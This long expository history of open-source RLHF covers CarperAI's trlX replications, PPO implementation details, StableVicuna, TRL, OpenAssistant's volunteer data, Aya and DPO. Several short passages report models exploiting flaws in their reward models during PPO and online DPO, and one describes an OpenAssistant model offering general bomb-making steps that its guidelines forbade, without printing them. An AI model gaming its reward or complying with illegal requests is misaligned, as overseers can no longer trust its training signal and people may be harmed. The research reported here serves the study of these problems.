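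CarperAI trained SFT models in four sizes, from 440 million to 20 billion parameters. It then fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J into a reward model on 92,534 of the comparisons and used it to tune all four models with PPO. Human raters compared summaries from each PPO model with summaries from the SFT model of the same size. They preferred the PPO summary more than 70% of the time at about 6 billion and 20 billion parameters. ILQL did slightly worse than PPO but used much less computing, and its summaries were noticeably shorter.

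Havrilla and colleagues concluded that their win rates were comparable to those in the original work. The comparison is loose because the OpenAI figure they used measures how often people preferred a model's summary to a human-written one, while their own measures improvement over an SFT model. They also do not state how many raters took part, so the precision of the 70% is unclear. The result is good evidence that trlX's PPO improved summaries, but weaker evidence that it matched OpenAI's.

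PPO slightly lowered ROUGE scores in both the original study and CarperAI's replication, even though people liked the summaries more. ROUGE scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a walkthrough of CarperAI's replication from January 2023, explains that a summary can resemble the human-written one without being the one people prefer.

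The second experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and models from 160 million to 20 billion parameters. At every size, raters preferred the PPO model to the SFT model at least 60% of the time, and ILQL did about as well. PPO needed more care because the models learned to exploit the reward model if training went on too long or the KL penalty was too weak, so the researchers used large batches and stopped early.

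This second replication also helped clarify which step of tuning lowered benchmark scores. Tuning had lowered some of OpenAI's scores but not those of Anthropic's larger models, and Anthropic had skipped SFT, so the cause was unclear. Havrilla and colleagues tested PPO on the same models with and without SFT first. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the 6.9-billion-parameter base model scored 56%. SFT lowered the score to 40%, and PPO after SFT barely changed it. PPO applied directly to the base model raised its score to 61%. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, SFT lowered the same model's score from 15% to 3%, while PPO alone left it at 15%.

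SFT therefore seems to have caused most of the loss, at least with this data. The example answers were replies that language models had written for Anthropic's crowdworkers, and better examples might have done less harm. Skipping SFT also worked only for the two larger models, since PPO could not raise the reward of the smaller ones without it. Still, outsiders had used open models and software to run a comparison that neither laboratory had published.

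### Details missing from the papers

Researchers could have working code without being able to explain why it worked. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation study from scratch and recorded every choice that affected the result. The team came from Hugging Face, the Canadian research institute Mila and the Chinese games company NetEase. They picked summarisation because the texts are short and bad summaries are easy to recognise, which lets researchers find and fix mistakes quickly.

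The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, repeating each run with four random seeds, which determine the random choices made during training. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 instead of human raters to choose between each model's summary and the human-written one. GPT-3.5 chose the summaries of the best 6.9-billion-parameter model nearly 80% of the time, and both larger sizes beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released from the original study. The work used machines with eight H100 GPUs on Hugging Face's cluster. For the largest runs, the team still moved the reference and reward models from GPU memory to the machine's ordinary memory.

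Their paper lists 25 numbered details, one of which concerns how a model learns to stop writing. During training, a GPU processes several texts together, and the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all are the same length. Programmers often reuse the end-of-text token for padding. Because the training code ignores padding, it then also ignores the real end of each text. The model never learns to produce an end-of-text token, so it often keeps writing until it hits the length limit. Huang and colleagues fixed this by giving padding its own token.

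The end-of-text token also matters in PPO. Huang and colleagues' reward model learned to score a summary only at that token, and the numbers it produced at other positions were meaningless and almost always negative, so a summary without the token had no valid score. Following what they believed OpenAI had done, they gave every such summary a fixed score of −1, which also taught the summarizing model to be brief. CarperAI's walkthrough set out to copy the same study but trained a different kind of reward model, which used the end-of-text token as padding and spread the loss over all the tokens after the point where two summaries diverge.

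Another detail concerns dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. PPO has to compare the probability of each token under the current model with its probability under the model that wrote the answer. It calls the ratio of the two ρ and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

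Here *A* is the advantage, which measures how much better the result was than the value network predicted, and ε is 0.2. To prevent sudden large changes, the clip function limits ρ to between 0.8 and 1.2, so making a good token more than 20% more probable in one round of updates does not improve the objective further.

Before the first update the two models are identical, so ρ should be exactly 1. But dropout disables different parts of the network in each calculation, so the same token might get a probability of 0.30 in one and 0.39 in the next. The ratio is then 1.3, which is above the limit, so PPO stops learning from a good token before the model has changed. The same noise makes the KL penalty unreliable. Turning dropout off with a single setting solves both problems, but someone who didn't know this might spend weeks adjusting everything else.

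Results also depended on luck. In two of the runs with the smallest model, the reward rose higher than in the others, but the model began running words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred its summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The reward model was probably part of the problem, since at 1 billion parameters it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger sizes. A student with one GPU and time for one run could easily have concluded that the method did not work. Bai and colleagues had warned that small models can mislead alignment researchers, and these runs are an example.

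OpenAI had been unusually open about the 2020 study, releasing code, data and a trained model, but Huang and colleagues still had to infer some of its methods. OpenAI trained on a million summaries with only 116,722 posts in its training set, so Huang and colleagues made what they called an educated guess that it had gone through the posts more than eight times. They worked out the rule about unfinished summaries partly by noticing that the released model always finished within 48 tokens.

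Groups with enough hardware can also make up for what they do not know by trying many runs. Castricato said that the secret to PPO was stopping bad runs early, and that a researcher can usually spot one within three or four updates. Someone who can start 300 runs and abandon 99% of them is left with three good ones. Most volunteers did not have the hardware for this, so a written list of implementation details was more useful to them than to a frontier laboratory. Huang and colleagues also published their code, models and training records, including those of the failed runs.

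### The promised model and StableVicuna

CarperAI had intended trlX to lead to the open instruction-following model it promised in October 2022. EleutherAI and a startup called Multi were to train it, and Scale AI and Humanloop were to help collect human feedback. Habib, writing for Humanloop, said the partners would train the model from scratch, with 70 billion parameters and a "chinchilla-optimal" dataset. One line of the announcement described the training in the past tense, but Habib made clear that it had not yet happened.

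The phrase refers to a 2022 DeepMind study, which found that training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of computing. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that means about 1.4 trillion tokens. Training the base model alone would have taken nearly twice as much computing as GPT-3.

The partners appear never to have released it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows that CarperAI opened a public repository for the project on 10 October 2022 and last changed it on 8 November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out. The repository contained less than six kilobytes of material, a list of open research questions under the placeholder heading "BigModelName". When EleutherAI described the trlX team's achievements in October 2024, it mentioned models the team had tuned from other people's work but none it had trained from scratch.

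In February 2023, Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of base models. The largest had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which made it almost exactly the base model CarperAI had planned. Its release probably removed much of the reason to continue with that plan.

CarperAI's team produced StableVicuna, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters that Stability AI released in April 2023. It was built on Vicuna, a version of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA that a group of university researchers had already tuned for conversation. Duy Phung, one of trlX's developers, tuned Vicuna further with SFT, then trained a reward model and ran PPO with trlX.

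For SFT he used OpenAssistant's volunteer-written conversations and two collections of answers generated by OpenAI's models. The reward model was trained on about 517,000 preferences, of which only 7,213 came from OpenAssistant. Anthropic had published 160,800, and the other 348,718 came from a Stanford collection of people's preferences among replies to online questions and instructions.

StableVicuna, which Stability AI called the world's first open-source chatbot trained with RLHF, was only partly open. Meta did not allow others to redistribute LLaMA, so Stability AI published only the differences between StableVicuna's weights and LLaMA's. Users had to apply to Meta for LLaMA's weights and combine the two. The Decoder's *Stability AI's new open-source chatbot uses ChatGPT's special sauce* noted that the terms also ruled out commercial use, and the European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna*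 entry records that Meta had never disclosed LLaMA's training data.

StableVicuna showed that a small team could take a downloaded model through all three steps of RLHF and let others examine the result. However, it was less than a fifth of the promised size. The 2022 announcement had also listed startups among those who needed an open model, but they could not build products on StableVicuna. A year later, Nathan Lambert, who had worked on RLHF at Hugging Face, wrote in Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* that nobody had yet produced a fully open replication of the tuning process behind ChatGPT.

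### Why TRL outlasted trlX

Castricato left Stability AI in the summer of 2023, and some of the people behind trlX later worked at SynthLabs, a startup he co-founded. Havrilla and colleagues presented their paper on the library in December 2023. The last update to its code came on 8 January 2024. By March 2025, trlX had 4,592 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like, and 98 unresolved issues, according to Ecosyste.ms.

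TRL, which Castricato once considered dead, is still active. Hugging Face took over its maintenance and released version 1.0 on 31 March 2026. It now covers more than 75 tuning methods, and users download it about 3 million times a month. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) attributes the library's survival to a design based on the assumption that methods will keep changing.

The maintainers of the TRL library keep each training method largely separate, even when this means repeating much of the same code, because the parts that methods need keep changing. Their main example is the reward model. PPO needs one, but DPO does not. Newer methods for mathematics and programming again need something to score answers, but it can be a simple program that checks whether the answer is right. Code written around the original reward model would have become outdated twice. The maintainers also divide the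 library into a stable part, where they avoid changes that would break other people's programs, and an experimental part for new methods.

This explanation comes from TRL's designers, but trlX's history is consistent with it. The documentation for trlX lists only two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and ILQL, and by late 2023 many small teams were moving to DPO. Castricato thought ILQL could have become the popular choice if it had appeared just after ChatGPT, though he admitted DPO was simpler.

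Staffing probably mattered more than design, since paid developers could have added DPO to trlX. Stability AI had backed CarperAI, so company money alone does not explain the difference. Hugging Face had a more lasting reason to keep paying, because its business depends on people using its website, and TRL works directly with the models and datasets there. trlX did little for Stability AI's image-generation business. TRL also suited the newcomers who arrived after ChatGPT's release, many of whom had one GPU and a small model.

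Other programs took over the large-scale work for which CarperAI had designed trlX. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) coordinates PPO's four models. It can place them on different GPUs and use a specialised program to generate answers. Its team included employees of ByteDance, Tencent, NetEase and Alibaba. In October 2024, EleutherAI and SynthLabs added preference tuning to GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's training software. They reported that it ran 30% to 40% faster than TRL on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The new tools covered reward models and DPO, but the two groups left reinforcement learning for later.

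TRL's lead over these programs depends on the measure. Hugging Face counted 3 million monthly downloads for TRL and 3,600 for OpenRLHF, but such counts include automatic installations, and other popular tuning programs install TRL as a component. TRL had only about twice as many GitHub stars as OpenRLHF, and ByteDance's veRL had more than either. Hugging Face acknowledges that several competitors handle very large models better.

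Von Werra wrote TRL for the PPO algorithm. The library still supports PPO, but Hugging Face does not include it among the main methods it lists as stable in version 1.0. The list includes GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train R1. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. It needs no value network, so it keeps one fewer model in memory than PPO.

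## Preference data written and ranked by volunteers

By early 2023, trlX and TRL let outsiders run all three steps of RLHF, but much of the preference data they used came from people OpenAI and Anthropic had paid. A group that wanted other languages, or a different standard for a good answer, had to collect its own data. OpenAssistant tried to collect such data with volunteers.

LAION ran Open Assistant, and Yannic Kilcher promoted it to his large YouTube audience. In Super Data Science Podcast's *SDS 733* (2023), Kilcher recalled that open source had nothing comparable to ChatGPT when it appeared, and he thought the main thing missing was data. LAION's *Introduction to Open Assistant for developers* lists Kilcher, technical lead Andreas Köpf, organisational lead Christoph Schuhmann and Huu Nguyen of the company Ontocord among the founders. They planned to follow InstructGPT's three steps.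 The earliest message in the data dates from 16 January 2023, less than seven weeks after ChatGPT's release.

### Conversation trees and single-step tasks

OpenAI could ask paid contractors to finish tasks they started, but a volunteer might leave after five minutes. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte et al., 2023) describes how the project dealt with this by dividing each conversation into single steps that different people could complete.

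Volunteers built conversation trees. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, and several others each wrote a reply as the assistant. More volunteers then responded to those replies as the user, and the two roles kept alternating. Any path from the opening prompt to a later message reads as an ordinary conversation, so one tree contains several conversations that share a beginning. People can also rank the replies to the same prompt. A single tree could therefore supply both example answers for SFT and comparisons for a reward model.

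Volunteers chose a type of task or let the website assign one that the trees needed. Writing opening prompts was so popular that the organisers used a lottery to select which ones went forward for replies, with only a fixed number open at any time. Replying as the assistant took much longer because a good answer often required research, yet many volunteers said they enjoyed it most. Volunteers could also continue a conversation as the user, label messages, or rank replies.

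Each new tree began in a review state, in which several people checked the opening prompt. If they found spam or unsuitable content, the software abandoned the tree. Otherwise the tree entered a growing state, and the software kept issuing tasks for it until the tree reached a preset limit, such as a maximum number of messages. Each step was saved separately, so no work was lost when a volunteer left partway through a session.

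### Points, spam and moderators

Labelling was the first check against bad data. Volunteers marked whether a message was spam or broke the rules, and rated it on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity and politeness. The software removed a message once several people had marked it as spam. Moderators reviewed messages that volunteers had marked for hate speech, sexual content or personal information.

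Volunteers earned points for their work and competed on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. The software held back a large share of the points for a reply until other people had judged it, and took points away if they marked it as spam, so there was less to gain from rushing. A small group of moderators also used a private leaderboard called the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and downvotes on their messages, to decide which accounts to check first.

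The easiest way to cheat was to paste in an answer from ChatGPT. The guidelines prohibited this, and the team banned people it caught and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that these checks could not find everything.

The guidelines also determined which replies a reward model would learn to score highly. They told rankers to put accuracy and helpfulness first and to disregard their own beliefs and the length of a reply. Rankers were to place an admission of ignorance below a correct reply but above a wrong one. Anyone could propose changes to these rules on GitHub.

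The team tested the moderation by running Detoxify, a program that estimates how toxic a text is, on about 75,000 messages in five languages. As expected, deleted messages had a higher average obscenity score (1.97%) than those that stayed (0.57%), but both averages were very low. A toxicity program could not have done the moderators' job, because volunteers also removed messages for factual errors or bad grammar, and deleting one message deleted all the replies beneath it.

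### Merging rankings that disagree

Even OpenAI's paid contractors had often disagreed on rankings. OpenAssistant had several volunteers rank each set of replies independently, then combined their rankings using ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987.

Suppose that seven volunteers rank three replies, A, B and C:

| Number of volunteers | Best | Middle | Worst |
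|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Five of the seven volunteers ranked A above B, and five ranked B above C. But four ranked C above A, so no single ranking can match all three majorities.

Ranked pairs goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. Here it accepts A over B and B over C, which have five votes each. Together these place A above C, so the method discards the four-vote majority for C over A. The final order is A, B, C.

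A reward model trained on this order would learn that A is better than C, although most of the seven volunteers preferred C. When majority preferences form a circle, any ranking has to overrule at least one majority, and this method overrules the smallest. The merged order does not record how close each vote was, so the reward model treats a 4–3 split the same as a unanimous choice.

### What they collected, and who they were

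More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks. The first dataset, OASST1, contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Language models wrote 8,576 of the messages and people wrote the rest.

Only 10,968 of the 66,497 trees were complete, about one in six. Most of the others probably never got started, because the project had far more prompts than people willing to answer them. OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* breaks down the later version, in which 44,550 of 70,642 trees were single prompts still waiting in the lottery. Another 4,319 were awaiting review, moderators had halted 3,089, and the software had dropped 1,708 for low quality.

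The volunteers were unrepresentative of the public. In a survey with 270 respondents, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. About 41% said they had never contributed to a community project before, which suggests that OpenAssistant attracted people from outside the usual open-source circles. About 96% were glad they had taken part, though 41% found the tasks repetitive. The team recruited respondents through Discord, where active and satisfied contributors were easiest to find, so the last two figures probably make volunteers look more satisfied than they were.

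Some people also contributed much more than others. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the data probably over-represent the values and interests of these heavy users. The ranked pairs method cannot correct this, because it combines only the rankings that volunteers submitted.

The mix of languages was uneven too. In the completed trees of OASST2, 48% of messages are in English, 21% in Spanish and 10% in Russian. The large share of Spanish may be partly due to Carlos Santana, whom the team thanked for promoting the website to Spanish speakers. Esperanto has 295 messages, compared with 80 for Arabic and 24 for Korean, and Hindi has none. Volunteers wrote in the languages they cared about, and nobody had the authority or the money to get them to write in others.

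### Models trained on the data

The team tuned several base models, including EleutherAI's Pythia, Meta's LLaMA, and Falcon from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The scores below come from automatic tests. The Vicuna Elo rating is based on head-to-head comparisons of answers, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of them. OpenAI Evals is a varied collection of tests, and HumanEval measures the share of short programming problems a model solves.

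| Model | Vicuna Elo | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Pythia 12B, SFT | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LLaMA 30B, SFT | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 30B, RLHF | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Falcon 40B, SFT on top-ranked conversations only | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon 40B, SFT on a mixture of datasets | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |

One Falcon model has a higher Elo rating than ChatGPT but solves only 9% of the programming problems, while ChatGPT solves 72%. Mixing in other instruction datasets improved the test scores but lowered the Elo rating. Training on the volunteers' conversations seems to have made models' replies do better in comparisons without much improving the abilities the other tests measure. Kilcher and colleagues say the conflicting results might mean that automatic tests are unsuitable or that different data produce different abilities.

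They also say that their models consistently outperformed the base models on a set of standard language tasks, but their results are a little weaker than that. Falcon improved from 72.3 to 74.0 or more, while Pythia fell from 60.33 to 60.28. For LLaMA, their tuned 30-billion-parameter models narrowly beat a 65-billion-parameter base model.

According to the abstract of the paper's April 2023 version, people comparing answers preferred OpenAssistant's 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.7%. heise's launch report, *OpenAssistant*, identified the model as the tuned Pythia 12B and suggested that people may have liked it partly because it censored less than ChatGPT.

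In an example from the paper's appendix, GPT-3.5 refused to explain how to build a bomb, while OpenAssistant advised against it and then offered general steps anyway. The project's guidelines favoured warning people about dangers over refusing whole categories of request, but they did call for refusing illegal ones, so this answer broke them. A preference study that rewards compliance would not necessarily penalise such an answer.

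The near-tie is also hard to reconcile with the automatic tests. The Elo ratings in the table imply that the Pythia model would win only about 34% of comparisons with ChatGPT, and it scored 0.10 on OpenAI Evals, compared with 0.87 for ChatGPT. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) left the near-tie out of the abstract of the revised paper, published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

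### Why reinforcement learning helped less than expected

The LLaMA model trained with RLHF has an Elo rating 89 points higher than the one trained only with SFT, enough to win about 63% of comparisons between them. But it solved 15% of the programming problems, compared with 20% for the SFT model, and its OpenAI Evals score was barely different. OpenAI had reported much more consistent improvement for InstructGPT.

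Kilcher and colleagues suspect a problem with their reward model, which was trained on OpenAssistant volunteers' rankings of answers written by other volunteers. OpenAI's contractors had ranked answers written by OpenAI's supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. The OpenAssistant team already used its volunteers' rankings for quality control, so it could train the reward model without collecting more.

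Those rankings may have prepared the reward model poorly for PPO. Volunteers' answers may vary in effort, spelling and knowledge, and a reward model can learn to score the careful ones higher. But a language model's bad answers are often fluent, tidy and wrong, and a reward model trained on few of them has had little chance to learn to give them low scores.

CarperAI got more consistent gains from PPO using Anthropic's comparisons of model-written replies, which fits this explanation. But CarperAI also used different base models, software settings and judges, so its results cannot show which difference was responsible. A direct test would train two reward models, one on rankings of human answers and one on rankings of the SFT model's answers, and keep everything else the same. The OpenAssistant team planned to collect the second kind of ranking, which its developer guide had mentioned as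 a possible later step.

### Closure and the second dataset

Kilcher announced the end of the project in a video on 24 October 2023. According to Willison, in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the organisers considered other teams' use of the data a success but could no longer justify the work of running the servers and moderation teams.

Some users felt let down by Open Assistant. In a GitHub post titled *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, JuliaBonita complained that the project had promised a revolution and then gone quiet, and blamed its leaders more than its finances. A volunteer answered that everyone involved had jobs and that such work is hard to fund. Someone replying for the team said that "all founding team members had other obligations" and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to take over.

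Contributions had already dropped sharply. OASST1 contains what people supplied in the three months before its release in April, about 54,000 messages a month. The final dataset, OASST2, includes everything up to 5 November and has 208,584 messages, about 47,000 more. That is about 7,000 a month over almost seven months. Kilcher told the podcast that the early momentum had belonged to a special time and that interest had since waned. By then, helping OpenAssistant was no longer the obvious way to get a free chatbot or an open-weight model, because people had other choices, including Meta's Llama 2.

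OASST2 is still a useful improvement on the first version. It has 13,854 completed trees with 135,174 messages, up from 10,968 and 92,365. The number of trees of all kinds grew by only about 4,000, so much of the later work went into filling out conversations that others had begun. The public chatbot, which depended on computing power from Stability AI and Hugging Face, is offline, but the models can still be downloaded. LAION's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the code and data are licensed under Apache 2.0. Each model carries the licence of its base model, so those built on the original LLaMA came with the same restrictions as StableVicuna.

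Kilcher considered the data the project's main success, since "other people can train models too". Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington soon did. In May 2023 they published QLoRA, which saves memory by applying LoRA to a base model compressed to four bits per weight, and used it to train the Guanaco family of chatbots on about 9,000 conversations from OASST1, keeping only the top-ranked reply at each point. Tuning the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, took 24 hours on one GPU. GPT-4 rated its answers to a small set of questions nearly as high as ChatGPT's.

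Guanaco did not use a reward model or reinforcement learning. The volunteers' rankings served only to select good examples for SFT. This was a more modest use than the organisers had planned, but any small team could copy it. Nvidia's researchers instead used the quality ratings in a method called SteerLM, which lets users ask a model for more or less of a trait such as humour. Meta's researchers used 3,200 of the conversations as starting examples in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), in which a model learns to judge its own answers.

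### Aya, a volunteer project with a company behind it

Aya began in January 2023, the same month as OpenAssistant's collection, at the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models. The lab provided the website and staff, and fluent speakers of each language wrote prompts and answers or corrected existing ones. Aya also appointed volunteer ambassadors to recruit contributors for particular languages.

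Cohere's lab released the Aya dataset in February 2024, with roughly 204,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages, produced by about 3,000 people in 119 countries. OpenAssistant had more than four times as many contributors but collected about 70,000 assistant replies. The totals are not strictly comparable, because many of Aya's pairs were edited versions of existing text and OpenAssistant's volunteers spent much of their time rating and ranking. Even so, Aya got far more written answers per person, and it covered languages missing from OpenAssistant's OASST2 dataset, such as Yoruba and Telugu. Recruiting volunteers language by language probably explains much of the difference.

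Aya's volunteers rated one another's work, but the dataset consists of example answers for supervised fine-tuning, not rankings of alternative answers, so it did not replace OpenAssistant's preference data. When Cohere's researchers later applied preference tuning in many languages, they used answers and judgements generated by models. The project avoided OpenAssistant's staffing problem because Cohere had its own reasons to want multilingual data, and its lab went on to release several more Aya models.

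### Proposals for a more lasting supply

*The future of open human feedback* (Shachar Don-Yehiya and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) examines why open preference data remain scarce. Its co-authors include Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's lab during Aya. Frontier laboratories collect most human feedback and keep it private, and they can gather more whenever people use their chatbots. An open project usually collects one dataset and stops. OpenAssistant closely fits this pattern, since many of the volunteers who judged answers for its chatbot did not go on to use it.

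The researchers looked for remedies in Wikipedia, open-source software and citizen science. They mainly propose connecting feedback to specialised models that contributors want. Speakers of Basque, for instance, might use a Basque assistant and correct its mistakes. The corrections would improve their assistant and go into a public pool that anyone could use to train a general model. Contributors would have a reason to continue after the novelty wore off, and the pool would contain judgements of answers from current models instead of old ones.

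This would do more to encourage people to contribute than to reduce the work and expense of running the project. Somebody would still have to pay for the servers, remove personal information and deal with spam, which OpenAssistant's organisers could no longer manage. A specialised model also needs to be good enough that people choose it over a free commercial chatbot.

Part of such a system already existed when the article appeared. In 2024 Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend, who all worked on the article, released ShareLM, a browser extension that lets people donate their conversations with chatbots and rate the replies. Users can delete a conversation before it leaves their computer. ShareLM removes most of the effort of contributing, because people rate conversations they were having anyway. However, it was released with only the shared pool and no specialised model that would improve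 in return.

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere launched in 2023, gave visitors a more immediate reward, free use of strong models. In exchange, they chose the better of two anonymous answers. The researchers published 33,000 of these comparisons that July. Unlike OpenAssistant's rankings, the comparisons covered answers written by models. Each new model also gave visitors a reason to return. The project became a company in 2025.

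## Direct preference optimization and its spread to small teams

In May 2023, the month Guanaco appeared, six Stanford researchers published *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced a way to train directly on preference rankings without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They derived the method, DPO, from the same objective that PPO maximises, and in theory both methods lead to the same model.

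### How the reward model drops out

RLHF looks for the language model whose answers have the highest reward after subtracting the KL penalty. PPO approaches that model by trial and error, but mathematicians can write it down exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta} \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here π_ref is the reference model, normally the SFT model. The formula multiplies the probability the reference model gives an answer by a factor that grows with the reward. If the reference model gives two answers the same probability and one has a reward higher by β, the best model makes that one *e* (about 2.7) times as probable as the other. *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1.

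The formula was already known, but it was hard to use because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Read this way, any tuned model implies a reward, which is high for answers that tuning has made more probable. *Z*(*x*) is still unknown, but it depends only on the prompt. The loss for training a reward model uses only the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the *Z*(*x*) terms cancel. Putting the implied rewards into that loss gives the DPO loss:

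$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 1. The implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, a gap of 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the model in effect predicts a 57.4% chance that a person would prefer the chosen answer. The loss is about 0.55, down from 0.69 before training, when the gap was 0.

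The next correction is proportional to the remaining 42.6%, so pairs that the model already orders confidently have little effect. When the researchers tried a simpler version without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 and −4 also give a loss of 0.55. DPO can therefore make the preferred answer less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to other answers, which nobody has ranked.

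### What DPO saves and what it gives up

DPO needs no reward model or value network. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, this cuts the memory needed for training from about 250 gigabytes with PPO to 124. DPO also trains on a fixed set of answers, so it skips the slowest part of PPO, in which the model writes new answers between updates. Because the answers are fixed, a team can compute the reference model's probabilities in advance and then remove that model from memory.

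PPO scores new answers that the model writes during training, so it can correct a bad habit that appears halfway through. DPO gives this up because it trains only on the pairs in its dataset. If none of them contains the habit, nothing in the loss directly discourages it.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO with tools from the volunteer groups. For summarisation, they started from a version of EleutherAI's GPT-J that CarperAI had trained with trlX using supervised fine-tuning. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People who compared the two methods chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO beat human-written summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

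The evidence from dialogue was weaker. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model from the trlX examples but could not get it to outperform the untuned Pythia 2.8B. As a substitute, they generated 128 answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest, and DPO did about as well. Havrilla and colleagues had got clear gains from PPO on Anthropic's data, so the public model was probably a poor example of what PPO can do. None of the models in the DPO study had more than 6 billion parameters.

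### Comparisons on equal terms

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods using the same 13-billion-parameter starting model and the same preference data. The team worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, and the University of Washington. Across five datasets and 11 benchmarks, PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher than DPO. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

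The choice of data mattered much more than the choice between DPO and PPO. When researchers ran DPO on 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. A small team with a limited budget would have done better to look for good data than to get PPO working.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how much worse DPO performs without fresh answers from the model being trained. The Meta-led team tuned Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary offline DPO and with versions in which the partly trained model wrote new pairs. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model picked the best and worst answers to open-ended prompts. The team also ran GRPO for comparison.

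| Training method | New answers come from | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval, % of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | The starting model only | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | A copy refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | The current model | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | The current model | 58.1 | 75.2 |

When trained on newly generated answers, DPO matched GRPO in mathematics and beat it on AlpacaEval, which uses another language model to judge answers to everyday requests. In mathematics, it worked just as well when the copy of the model that generated the answers was refreshed only once every 100 updates. The weakness of ordinary DPO therefore seems to come more from old answers than from its loss function. But online DPO needs hardware to generate new answers and a way to score them, much of what small teams had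 hoped to avoid. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs for training and at least eight more for generating answers.

Training on newly generated answers does not always help. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, found that offline DPO improved on its baseline while online DPO made little difference. The researchers attribute the weak online result to the external reward model, whose errors the language model could exploit during training. Meta's team also used an external reward model but got the opposite result, so using one does not always cause this problem. The difference may be because the reward model was less reliable in some of the languages *CroCo* covered.

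Researchers have also proposed dozens of changes to the DPO loss that are supposed to improve it. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 versions, five times each, and tested it on school mathematics. None was significantly better than the original. The test could have missed modest gains, since one version averaged about 4 points higher than DPO but still failed the strict significance threshold required for 19 comparisons. Another version, SimPO, scored 11.5 points below DPO at this size but came first at 7 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues' warning about small models evidently applies to comparisons between tuning methods too. Li's whole study, about 240 training runs, took about 235 GPU-hours, little enough for one researcher to complete.

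### Who uses which method now

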